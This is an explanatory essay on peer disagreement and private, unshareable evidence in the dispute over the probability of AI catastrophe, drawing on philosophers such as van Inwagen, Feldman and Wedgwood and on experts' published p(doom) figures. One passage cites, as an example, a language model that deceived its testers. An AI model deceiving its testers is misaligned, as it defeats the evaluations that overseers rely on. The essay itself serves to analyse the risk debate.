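# Private evidence, tacit expertise and unshareable reasons in the dispute over AI catastrophe

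## What the dispute is about and what counts as private evidence

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. Researchers and journalists call the probability that a person gives to such an outcome p(doom). The concerned camp thinks a catastrophe is substantially likely this century, and the sceptical camp thinks it is very unlikely. Many people on both sides say they know something that their opponents do not and that they cannot simply share, such as a feel for how AI systems behave, facts from inside a company, or an understanding that took them years to reach. Whether such things count as evidence, and for whom, is a question in epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief.

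### The spread of opinion

Yann LeCun is near the bottom of the range. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported on 1 October 2026 that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put his estimate below 0.01%, a figure they take from an undated list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The same list puts superforecasters, generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, at 0.38%. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys give an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's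 *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The warnings that made news in September 2026 included much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026), and he called it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). At the top of the range, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Growiec and Prettner report an estimate above 95% for Eliezer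 Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of the danger for many years.

These figures are not all estimates of the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction, some other existential catastrophe, or a permanent loss of human control. Axios reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute describes the same 25% as a chance of human extinction. According to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute's own survey question from the spring of 2026 concerned a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Most people could survive a disaster on that scale. One person's estimate can also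 differ from one occasion to another. Hinton usually says 10 to 20%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of comments by AI scientists, quotes him in 2024 putting his own estimate at more than 50%.

Two people may also reach the same number for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner split the probability into four parts. Transformative AI, meaning machines that outperform people at every economically valuable task, arrives within some period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals clash with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. And if its goals are good at first, p₄ is the probability that nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. The total is

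p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities at one half gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%, close to the 20% on record for Bengio. Treating arrival as certain, with p₂ and p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5, also gives about 20%, which is within the 10 to 25% on record for Amodei. To reach LeCun's lower figure, Growiec and Prettner keep a 50% chance of arrival and set each of the other three at 1%. They chose these inputs as illustrations, and none of the people named has endorsed them. Still, the formula shows that a private reason may affect only one of the four probabilities. Someone who has seen an unreleased model may know more than the rest of us about how soon transformative AI will arrive, without necessarily knowing more about whether its goals would be good.

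The dispute is hard to explain by saying that one camp simply knows less. Three Turing laureates shared one prize for the same body of work, and only LeCun remains unworried. Among the concerned, Paul Christiano once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. On the sceptical side, the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* dismisses the probability estimates as guesswork, and one of its authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. The camps do know somewhat different things. In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the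 least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with machine learning. These differences are a poor reason to dismiss either side, but they do make it worth asking what each has that the other lacks.

### Peers, and what they owe each other

Philosophers usually start from a simpler case than AI. Suppose two weather forecasters, Ana and Ben, have the same charts, the same training and equally good records. Ana gives rain at the weekend a 70% chance and Ben gives it 30%. They compare notes and find no mistakes. What should each now believe about the chance of rain?

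Ana and Ben are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. In the collection *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield (2010) give the term a strict sense, in which peers share all their evidence and are equal in the abilities and dispositions needed to interpret it. They add that real people rarely, if ever, meet that standard. Peers need not be experts, because the definition requires only that they be equal, so two beginners who have read the same page can be peers.

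Conciliationism is the view that you should move substantially towards a peer's opinion when you learn that the peer disagrees with you. On the simplest version, Ana and Ben split the difference and both say 50%. Other conciliationists would have them suspend judgement. The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your opinion after learning that a peer disagrees. Feldman and Warfield know of nobody in the debate who thinks that you can always ignore a peer.

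The argument for moving is that Ana cannot conclude that Ben made a mistake just because he saw the same evidence and got a different answer, since Ben could conclude the same about her. She counts him as a peer, so she already accepts that in general he is as likely to be right as she is. Unless she has some special reason to think that he slipped this time (he was tired, say, or misread a scale), the most she can conclude is that one of them has probably gone wrong and that she does not know which. His disagreement is then higher-order evidence, meaning that it bears on how well she has read the charts rather than directly on clouds and pressure.

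A defender of the steadfast view can object at several points, one of which is the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to any proposition. If the thesis is false, the same charts might permit both 70% and 30%, and neither forecaster need have made a mistake. Feldman and Warfield treat the question as open.

The argument for moving assumes that the two parties have equal evidence and equal ability. If either assumption fails, Ana may have a symmetry-breaker, a reason to think one party more likely to be right than the other. Much of the public quarrel over AI consists of people offering symmetry-breakers about ability. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. He also said that its adherents in the laboratories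 are paranoid in a way that leads them to make bad decisions. If he is right, their opinions deserve less weight whatever evidence they hold. But he would need grounds for the charge other than their view of AI. Otherwise he is assuming, as Ana first did, that anyone who disagrees must have made a mistake.

Someone who claims private evidence can grant that an opponent is equally clever and level-headed, and dispute only that the two have the same evidence. Feldman and Warfield describe a forecaster in nearly this position. She disagrees today with a competitor who is generally as good as she is. One of them may have information that the other lacks, but she cannot tell which. Feldman and Warfield leave open whether the strict notion of a peer applies to such a case. The dispute over AI looks much more like her situation than like the case of the shared charts.

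### Three kinds of private evidence

Private evidence is evidence that one party has and the other lacks because the holder cannot put it into words, would take too long to explain it, or is not allowed to disclose it. A chart that someone has merely forgotten to forward does not count, because they could easily send it.

Some evidence cannot be put into words. Feldman and Warfield mention two chess players of equal rank who disagree about whether White has the better position. One of them may see at a glance that White does, and be right about such positions far more often than chance, without being able to list the reasons. This is tacit expertise, skill in judging that its holder cannot fully state as rules or reasons. A person may also have evidence they cannot put into words without having a trained skill or a track record. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, for example, has wondered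 whether he has an insight into free will that he cannot convey to equally able philosophers who disagree with him. In the AI dispute, the people who appeal to tacit expertise are machine learning practitioners, who have trained many systems and have come to sense which methods will work. That sense may support either side, as Hinton and LeCun show, and even the person who has it can find it hard to tell from a guess. Hinton, whose hands-on experience few can match, told CNN that people who put a probability on AI doom are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reports.

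Other evidence can be put into words, but it takes too many words to share easily. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published their case in 2025 as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their claim as a conditional, that everyone dies if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. The book is public, but a reader who finishes it unpersuaded has objections, people who have long studied the risk arguments have replies, and the reader will have objections to those replies. If the force of the case comes from having followed hundreds of these exchanges to the end, only someone willing to spend years on them can fully grasp it. A sceptic who has spent as many years studying why such arguments fail can make the same claim about the opposing case.

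Some private reasons are easy to state, but the people who hold them are not allowed to share them. Laboratory insiders see unreleased models and internal test results, and duties of confidence often forbid them to describe what they have seen. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning. He says that executives choose careful phrases for the press, and that he hears the same people "express fear privately", as International Business Times quotes him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) welcomes Coxon's testimony about what people at the two companies think, which Coxon is in a position to give, but considers some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. On this view, much of what the public learns from an insider is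 higher-order evidence that well-placed people are afraid. What they fear, and how good their grounds are, may well remain undisclosed.

People may keep evidence private because they promised an employer they would, or because sharing it would create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, biological weapons appear on most lists of ways AI might help kill very large numbers of people, and anyone who had worked out a usable way to make one would be right to keep it secret. They could still say "I know of a way, and I will not describe it", but someone who knew of no way could say the same, and a listener could not tell from this statement alone which of them was telling the truth.

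Some people have more than one of these kinds of evidence. Christiano, for example, has trained models, has studied the risk arguments for at least a decade, and now sits on a company's board. It still matters which kind he relies on at a given moment, because a doubtful listener would have to check each in a different way. The listener can test a tacit skill by its results without understanding it. Checking a long argument takes patience, or a trusted friend with more of it. Checking a secret requires an inspector whom both sides accept.

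### Odds and likelihood ratios

To calculate how much a reason should move someone who cannot examine it, it is easier to use odds than percentages. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds after the observation.

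On another weekend, Ana and Ben's shared charts lead them both to a 20% chance of rain, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a ship's captain gives Ana a pressure reading and asks her to keep it to herself. Readings like it come before 80% of wet weekends and 10% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Her odds become 8 to 4, a probability of about 67%. She tells Ben only that she now expects rain and cannot say why. Ben has worked with her for years and has counted how often she does this. She makes such announcements before 60% of wet weekends and 20% of dry ones. For him the likelihood ratio is 3, so his odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

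Neither has made a mistake so far. Ana has the reading, and Ben knows only that Ana is convinced. How much weight he should give her conviction depends on how often she is convinced when no rain comes, which is a fact about Ana and not about the captain's barometer. If another colleague who spoke to the same captain is also convinced, Ben should not multiply by 3 again, because that colleague's agreement adds little to what Ana has already told him. The same caution applies to ten worried employees of one laboratory who have all seen the same test.

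The AI dispute has no counterpart to Ben's count of wet and dry weekends. Nobody has watched a long run of AI catastrophes and noted how often insiders were alarmed beforehand, so a listener has to estimate the likelihood ratio by other means. The probabilities are also much further apart. Setting aside differences of definition and time frame, someone who started from the 0.01% on record for LeCun (odds of 1 to 9,999) would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,100 to reach the 10% that Hinton finds not unreasonable (odds of 1 to 9).

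The case of Ana and Ben raises two questions. The first is whether someone with private evidence may stand firm against an equally able opponent, who perhaps has private evidence of another sort. The second is what a listener without the evidence should believe. More people face the second question, and Shendruk (2026) raises it in *Stop trusting the extinction math* when she complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds "like he knows something we don't", as perhaps he does. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* demands to see the evidence behind such claims, because readers would not take an 80% forecast of an alien landing on trust, and a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. This is a strong point about what may justify a law, but it does not settle what Ben should think about the weekend, since he has good reason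 to move from 20% to 43% on the word of a colleague who will explain nothing.

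## The case for holding firm on evidence you cannot share

Nobody would call Ana stubborn for going to 67% while Ben stopped at 43%, because she had the captain's pressure reading and he didn't. If she had been free to show it to him, he would have seen at once why it mattered. Philosophers who defend the steadfast view have usually tried to justify something harder, which is keeping your opinion when an able opponent has understood everything you can tell them and still disagrees.

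### Van Inwagen and Lewis

Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. David Lewis, one of the most respected philosophers of his generation, believed that the two are compatible. They discussed the question many times, and van Inwagen became certain that Lewis understood every argument and distinction he knew. He therefore could not blame the disagreement on Lewis's ignorance, and he thought it absurd to blame it on a lack of ability. Lougheed's *Disagreement and Change of View* quotes van Inwagen's 1996 "best guess" that he had a philosophical insight "somehow denied to Lewis", which he did not know how to communicate.

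Peter van Inwagen's "We're Right. They're Wrong" (2010), a chapter in Feldman and Warfield's collection, explains the appeal of evidence that cannot be shared. Suppose that all evidence in philosophy is public, meaning that whoever has it could write it down or draw it on a blackboard. Then van Inwagen and David Lewis had the same evidence about free will. If Lewis was rational to think free will compatible with determinism, that evidence did not count against compatibility, so it did not support van Inwagen's view that the two are incompatible. Van Inwagen would then have had no evidence for his view. He was unwilling to call either himself or Lewis irrational, and he would not have to if he had further evidence that he could not write down.

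Van Inwagen sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and cannot explain how he knows. Mathematicians often feel sure of a theorem before they can prove it, and because they often find a proof later, they probably had some evidence all along. Philosophers also cite the chicken sexer, who supposedly tells male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. These examples make it hard to deny that people have evidence they cannot pass on. But in each case something can later show who was right, such as the wife saying she is angry, somebody finding the proof, or the chicks growing up. Nothing comparable has settled the question of free will, so the examples do not show that a philosopher's conviction is like the mathematician's.

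Van Inwagen himself raises another objection. He disagrees with able philosophers about many things, and he would have to suppose that each time some quirk of his brain had let him see what they could not. If it was the same quirk every time, he would in effect be claiming a better mind than theirs, and if it was a different one each time, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that one person had them all. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, replies that a person could claim such insight only in the rare dispute where both parties have done all they can to share their evidence. Whitaker admits that this is not completely satisfying, but it weakens the objection. The reply would not help someone who claimed special insight into AI and also into nuclear power, immigration and diet.

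In the end van Inwagen finds the idea of a private insight "hard to believe". He imagines the ghost of W. K. Clifford, the Victorian mathematician who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The ghost tells him that if he and Lewis had the same evidence, whatever led him to his own side did not track the truth, and he might as well have tossed a coin. Van Inwagen will not become agnostic about every controversial question and cannot believe that his opinions are irrational, but he admits that he cannot answer the ghost.

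According to Michael Thune, whose reading Lougheed reports, van Inwagen's real argument is that disagreement alone does not oblige us to suspend judgement. If it did, we would have to suspend judgement about nearly everything of interest in philosophy, which is not credible. This may be a respectable argument about philosophy as a whole, but it is little help to someone defending a forecast. A person who lowers their probability of AI catastrophe from 30% to 15% after talking to a sceptic has not suspended judgement about AI, let alone become a sceptic about everything.

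### Reasons that nobody can lay out in full

Ernest Sosa, also writing in 2010, argued that van Inwagen was wrong to treat having reasons that cannot be fully shared as a special gift, because it is normal for anyone with a considered opinion. Much of the support for such an opinion builds up over years of experience and reflection, most of which we have forgotten even though it still shapes our judgment. We could not set out all our reasons for an opponent, however willing we were. The argument for giving way to a peer assumes that both people have the same evidence, but two people who disagree about a large question can almost never establish this.

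The argument depends on the very plausible premise that full disclosure is impossible in practice. This premise also allows each party to call the other reasonable, since each may be responding well to a different stock of half-forgotten experience. But it does not establish whose stock is better. Sosa's point removes one argument for changing your mind, but a person who wants to hold firm still needs some reason to think that the hidden difference favours them.

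Whitaker proposes evidential seemings as an example of evidence that cannot be shared. An evidential seeming is the experience of a piece of evidence seeming to you to support a conclusion. Suppose you and I both know that a language model deceived its testers. It seems to you that this strongly supports the claim that later models will be dangerous, while it seems to me that it hardly does. I can tell you about my seeming, but I cannot give it to you. Whitaker compares this with perception. When it looks to you as if there is grass in front of you, you may believe that there is, unless you have some reason to doubt your eyes. You do not first have to prove that your eyes work. On this account, seemings about evidence provide the same kind of initial justification, which further evidence can also defeat.

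Treating a seeming as evidence is not simply restating the belief, because something can seem true to you without your believing it. In a familiar illusion, two lines go on looking unequal after you have measured them and know that they are the same length. A seeming can also come before the belief and lead you to it, as with the mathematician who has no proof yet. But it is very easy to count a seeming twice. As Whitaker notes, private evidence, if you have any, was already part of the total on which you based your opinion. If your 30% came from its seeming to you that the evidence pointed towards catastrophe, you cannot use that seeming as an additional reason for staying at 30% when you meet a sceptic.

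A seeming has a likelihood ratio, just as Ana's announcements did. If the evidence would seem to you to support catastrophe equally often whether or not one was coming, the ratio is 1 and your odds should not change. Whitaker raises a similar worry, which he calls the Parity Problem. After a long disagreement with a recognised peer, both parties may realise that things would seem exactly as they do if the other were right. He thinks this can undermine a person's justification, and his proposed solutions no longer rely on seemings alone. One, inspired by David Hume, lets practical considerations justify keeping a view that the evidence does not settle.

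*Reasonable Disagreement*, a blog post that reconstructs van Inwagen's argument step by step, accepts this possibility of error from the start. In this version, justified philosophical beliefs rest partly on states that are either real insights or mistakes that the believer cannot distinguish from insights. Van Inwagen and Lewis's discussions exposed no such mistake on either side, so both may keep their beliefs and call each other reasonable.

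A person can reasonably be confident even if he cannot tell from the inside whether he is right. A chicken sexer who is right about 98 chicks in 100 cannot tell which two he got wrong, but he should still be confident about the next one because he knows his success rate. Neither philosopher knows his. The reconstruction permits each of them to keep his belief but gives neither a reason to think that he is the one with the insight, so it is little help to someone who has to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe.

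Richard Feldman and David Christensen object that the opponent has private evidence too. Whitaker answers that you have your own seeming but only a report of your opponent's, and that you can learn from the report that the seeming convinced them but not how good it is. This goes too far, because Ben could weigh Ana's conviction without seeing her evidence by using the count he had kept. Whitaker is right that the report is hard to weigh when nobody has kept such a count, but your own seeming is also hard to weigh without one.

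### Believing that your evidence differs

Earl Conee, another contributor to Feldman and Warfield's volume, makes an argument that does not depend on private evidence being better than a report of it. He points out that people can say they have an insight even if nobody can communicate the insight itself. If Smith credibly says she has one, Jones knows she has it, and in that sense they share it. Conee then asks whether it must support the same opinion for both of them.

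He imagines Smith and Jones as students in a metaphysics class, considering the principle that any things, however unrelated, together make up a further thing. If the principle is true, your left shoe and the Moon together make up an object. Smith finds the principle intuitively true and Jones does not, and neither has any other reason for or against it. Their professor, whom they have every reason to trust, argues that an intuition supports a belief only for the person who has it. Both students now reasonably think that Smith is entitled to accept the principle and Jones is not.

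Conee relies on the claim that reasonably thinking a belief is reasonable for you gives you some reason to hold it, while reasonably thinking it is not weakens whatever reasons you had. This does not require Smith and Jones to be right about what is reasonable for them to believe. People can be reasonably mistaken about that, for instance because they have overlooked something that undermines their reasons. On Conee's claim, Smith ends up with more support for the principle than Jones does, and they may reasonably differ while each regards the other as reasonable.

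This argument depends on the premise that your reasonable opinions about evidence change what your evidence supports. The argument does not require the professor's lesson to be true, and Conee himself finds it "quite mysterious" why knowing about someone else's intuition should support a belief less than having the intuition. If the professor had taught that a reported intuition counts for as much as one's own, Smith and Jones could not have used this argument to justify their disagreement. The argument therefore concerns whether people are reasonable, and it does little to show that either of them is likely to be right.

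Suppose a young researcher joins a group whose senior members teach that outsiders' hunches about AI are worthless, and she has good grounds for trusting them. On Conee's argument, she could reasonably discount those hunches, and a newcomer to the rival camp could reasonably discount hers. Even if both are reasonable, we learn nothing from that about the chance of catastrophe. The AI camps also have opposite intuitions, whereas Jones only lacked Smith's.

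### Trusting yourself

Ralph Wedgwood's paper on moral disagreement, in the same Feldman and Warfield collection, rests on the premise that your own intuitions can guide you in a way that other people's cannot. If breaking a certain promise strikes you as wrong, you are thinking about the promise itself and can form a belief directly. If someone else tells you that it strikes them as fine, you learn a fact about their mind and have to decide what it indicates. Wedgwood compares this to litmus paper turning red, which is informative only because of what you already believe about litmus. He rejects as absurd the thought "I'm me, and he's not; so I'm probably right". Even your own past intuitions lack this special role, because remembering one only gives you information about yourself.

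Wedgwood seems right that there is this difference, but it is less clear that it justifies holding firm. Gurpreet Rattan replies, and Lougheed agrees, that conciliationists need only say that learning of a peer's contrary intuition can undermine your trust in your own, not that you should be guided directly by the peer's intuition. Wedgwood allows for this. He thinks that how far you should move depends on what you had reason to expect beforehand. For example, if you have disagreed with a friend about moral questions before and she always persuaded you in the end, you should now trust her intuitions more than yours.

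Two people can have almost the same record overall but very different records on the questions they disagree about, and the second record is what matters when they disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the weather, and Ana gets 900 right and Ben 880. They give different answers to only 30 of the questions, and Ana is right on 25 of those, or five times in six. If both had got exactly 900 right, each would have been right in half of their disagreements, however many there were. A person who holds firm is implicitly claiming to be in Ana's position on the question at hand.

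Wedgwood does not require Ana's grounds for that claim to be independent of the question they disagree about. If Ben says something that seems to her plainly false, that may itself give her reason to think he is less reliable than she had thought. This reasoning is sensible when the view is outrageous. In Wedgwood's example, you learn that you will one day admire the police for torturing suspects, which would make you doubt your future judgement rather than your present one. But if people reasoned this way about every opponent, nobody would ever have to learn from one. Wedgwood therefore concludes only that at least sometimes both parties may remain more confident of their own view than of the other's, though disagreement may often require them to lower their confidence. Each can then regard the other's belief as rational but false.

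Jennifer Lackey, also in work from 2010, bases the asymmetry on what people know about their own condition. You can usually tell that you are awake, sober and sincere, but you know less about whether your opponent is. In one of her cases, a colleague of several years denies that two and two make four. You are extremely confident that they do, with excellent reason, and you know that you are not joking or ill, so you conclude that something is wrong with him rather than split the difference. Lackey thinks that you should give way when your justified confidence is lower, as when two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Lougheed therefore classes her view as a hybrid.

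Lackey's argument works well for arithmetic but poorly for AI. The extreme estimates recorded for LeCun and Yampolskiy suggest that they are almost as confident as people are about a sum, but Lackey requires the confidence to be justified before the opponent speaks, and an extreme number does not show that it is. Knowing that you are sober also helps only against the kind of fault it rules out. Such a fault might explain why a colleague said something bizarre this morning, but hardly why he has held the same opinion about AI for ten years. And unlike Wedgwood's argument, Lackey's lets you hold firm in the clear cases by giving you reason to think that something has gone wrong with the other person, so it does not entitle you to call him reasonable.

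People are bad at detecting in themselves the faults that could last ten years, such as bias. Lougheed examines several things that might count as a special insight, including self-trust, the directness of one's own intuitions, introspection, and the discovery that one's opponent is biased. On bias he follows Nathan Ballantyne, who cites psychological research showing that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. They judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which does not reveal bias. In one study, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. LeCun complains that people in AI safety have an agenda. He could be right, but a sincere feeling that he has no agenda himself would not be good evidence that he has none, and the same holds for the people he criticises.

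Lougheed rejects the special insight view because both parties to a dispute can claim special insight. This objection seems decisive only if neither party has anything beyond the claim. A real chicken sexer and an impostor can both say "I can just tell", but that does not make them equally good at sexing chicks. Lougheed's objection does show that the claim alone cannot distinguish them. He defends holding firm on other grounds, chiefly that research may benefit when people keep working on disputed ideas. That could justify a laboratory in pursuing an unpopular theory of AI risk, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

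### Whether any of this covers a forecast about AI

Wedgwood's argument is probably the most promising of these for someone with a hunch about AI, and he applies it beyond morality. He thinks people also reasonably keep their views despite disagreement in theology, philosophy and some hard questions of history and social theory, where the undisputed facts leave more than one answer open. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are similar, since both camps can accept every published test result and still disagree about what happens next.

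The other half of Wedgwood's argument applies less well to hunches about AI. He suggests that we may take sensory experiences, apparent memories and moral intuitions at face value, without first checking their reliability. He argues that general rules of consistency don't settle how much weight such states deserve, so we need some special entitlement to rely on them. But a hunch that AI will end badly usually comes largely from other beliefs, about companies, governments and machines, and it doesn't become like a perception because the person has lost track of some of those beliefs. Wedgwood also says that people's beliefs about abstruse theoretical matters are usually much less reliable than their perceptions, unless they have special expertise. We can check the reliability of some hunches about the future by waiting to see what happens, and it would be odd to trust the uncheckable ones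 more.

His argument does apply directly to one part of the dispute, the moral question of what counts as a catastrophe. Two people might agree that machines will take over the important decisions and treat us kindly, but disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe. Each might reasonably rely on their own sense of what would be lost, but that sense would not justify a view about how likely the takeover is.

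Suppose a researcher puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% and says she has an insight she cannot convey, while an equally able sceptic puts it at 1%. She can use these arguments to stay at 30% only if she has already tried to share her evidence. Van Inwagen appealed to an insight only after years of discussion with Lewis, and Whitaker would reserve the appeal for whatever evidence is left after sharing has failed. If she and the sceptic have only exchanged a few posts, she may still be able to tell him what accounts for their disagreement.

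She also has to say what the insight is about, such as which of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities it concerns. If she can report only a feeling that the total should be 30%, she seems to have no insight beyond the opinion itself.

The hardest requirement is a reason to think that hunches of this kind are right more often than the sceptic's contrary hunches. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the reason might come from related questions on which she and the sceptic disagreed and that events have since settled, like the 30 questions that divided Ana and Ben. Without such a record she may still be reasonable in Conee's sense, but she has no good answer when the sceptic asks why the hidden evidence should favour her. Even with one, she should probably move somewhat towards the sceptic's view, because Ana was wrong on five of the 30. A sceptic who says that long experience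 has taught him to discount such fears has to meet the same requirements.

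## The case for giving way because the other side has private evidence too

A sceptic who disagrees with the researcher whose estimate is 30% may also have an insight he cannot convey. If so, each knows that the other has an insight they lack. Richard Feldman, co-editor of the collection *Disagreement*, thinks this removes most of the protection private evidence seemed to offer against having to give way.

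### Two insights instead of one

Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007) grew out of a class whose students disagreed about God and concluded that reasonable people can disagree. Feldman accepted that people who know different things can reasonably disagree. In his example, Early and Late both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, and Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. Both are reasonable when they disagree the next morning, but it is hard to see how they could still reasonably disagree once Late has told Early about the revision.

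An insight seems different because Late could not pass it on, but Feldman answers that Late could still tell Early that he has one. As Whitaker sets out the argument, each party can learn that the other has private evidence, and knowing that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. So unless you have some further reason to prefer your own private evidence, you should give a peer's equal weight and suspend judgement.

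Feldman supports this with an example. Two people with equally good eyesight look out at a university quad, and one seems to see the dean standing there while the other sees nobody. The first cannot reasonably conclude that the other's eyes are at fault just because the dean seems to be there. Feldman thinks people make the same mistake when they prefer their own insight to an opponent's and believe something "because, gosh darn it, my insight supports P". He also imagines two detectives, one with evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other with evidence against Righty. When each learns that the other has evidence, both should suspend judgement if the two cases are equally strong.

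A detective cannot tell from a report how good her colleague's file is, as Whitaker objected, but she also cannot know that her own is stronger. If she has a fingerprint and knows that detectives in her office often decide on much less, she has a reason to favour her own case before she opens the other file. Someone whose evidence is a strong feeling about AI cannot make this kind of comparison, because a feeling with poor grounds may be as strong as one with good grounds.

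### Is evidence of evidence really evidence?

The slogan version of Feldman's second step, "evidence of evidence is evidence", seems to be false as a general rule. *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) gives a counterexample. Somebody draws a card at random from a pack. John sees which card it is, but you learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. Since that knowledge would prove that the card is an ace, you now have evidence that John has evidence of an ace. But learning the colour doesn't change the chance of an ace, because 4 in 52 equals 2 in 26.

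One way to repair the rule is to say that the two pieces of evidence together must support the claim. Fitelson's counterexample is Joe, who has a full head of white hair. The white hair makes it more likely that John, who knows his age, knows that Joe is over 35, and men over 35 are more often bald. But the hair and the age together do not support the claim that Joe is bald. Feldman later proposed the weaker rule that anyone with evidence that another person has evidence for a claim must also have some evidence for it. Fitelson thinks a version of the card case refutes this too.

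Philosophers have kept revising the rule and objecting to the revisions. Comesaña and Tal (2015), in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, argue that earlier objections miss the rule's most important version, but they also find counterexamples to that version and suggest a new one. Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that their new version is false. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks Moretti's argument fails but offers another that he says succeeds.

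Conciliationists do not need a general rule. In Fitelson's case, John has not told anyone what he thinks the card is. If he looked at it and said he would bet on an ace, you should become much more confident that it is an ace, even though you still would not know the suit. You only need to ask how much more likely John would be to say this about an ace than about another card, which is a likelihood ratio. The same question applies to an opponent who reports an insight about AI.

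Biro and Lampert, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, raise an objection that applies even when your opponent has told you his conclusion. They distinguish between having what you take to be evidence and having something that really supports the claim. An opponent's disagreement shows only that he thinks he has evidence. If a respected colleague said he had evidence that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, they would think him a crank until they saw it. On their view, you have evidence against your own belief only when you know what the opponent's evidence is and can see that it bears on the question.

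But Biro and Lampert also say that trusting someone can give you a good reason to suspend judgement or even to defer. This concession gives Feldman most of what he needs for his argument. When Ben went from 20% to 43% on Ana's word, they would say that he had acquired a reason and not evidence, but he would still be at 43%. They defend the distinction by saying that if you have good evidence for a claim, the truth of the claim explains your evidence. This test does not seem to suit forecasts. Rain on Saturday does not explain a barometer reading on Friday, so even Ana, who had seen the reading, would fail the test.

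The difference between having evidence and thinking you have it still matters. Biro and Lampert imagine that someone has planted the evidence against Righty. The detective who found it is reasonable to think Righty guilty, and his colleague may be right to suspend judgement on hearing of it, but the evidence is worthless. *Evidence of Evidence as Higher Order Evidence* (2019) proposes treating evidence of evidence as higher-order evidence about the state of the person who has it. On this approach, the Kennedy theorist's announcement should hardly move us, because people so often make such announcements without evidence to support them. Many sceptics would say the same of announcements of an AI catastrophe, and whether they would be right is part of the dispute.

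### What happens when two people trade numbers

Suppose two researchers, A and B, both start by giving AI catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A then acquires private evidence that is six times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so her odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. B acquires different private evidence that is six times as probable if no catastrophe is coming, so his odds fall to 1 to 54, or about 2%. They tell each other only their starting and current probabilities.

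If A gives B's evidence full credit and thinks it is independent of hers, she multiplies her odds by 1/6 and is back at 1 to 9. B multiplies his by 6 and gets the same odds. Both now say 10%, although neither has learned what the other's evidence is. Splitting the difference between their original opinions would have given about 21%.

A may suspect that B's evidence is weaker than he thinks. If she credits it with a ratio of only 1/2, her odds become 3 to 9 and she falls only to 25%. If B discounts her evidence in the same way, using 2 in place of 6, he rises only to about 4%. Both have moved, but their probabilities still differ by a factor of more than six. They could agree about the logic and each other's honesty, and disagree only about how far to discount each other's evidence.

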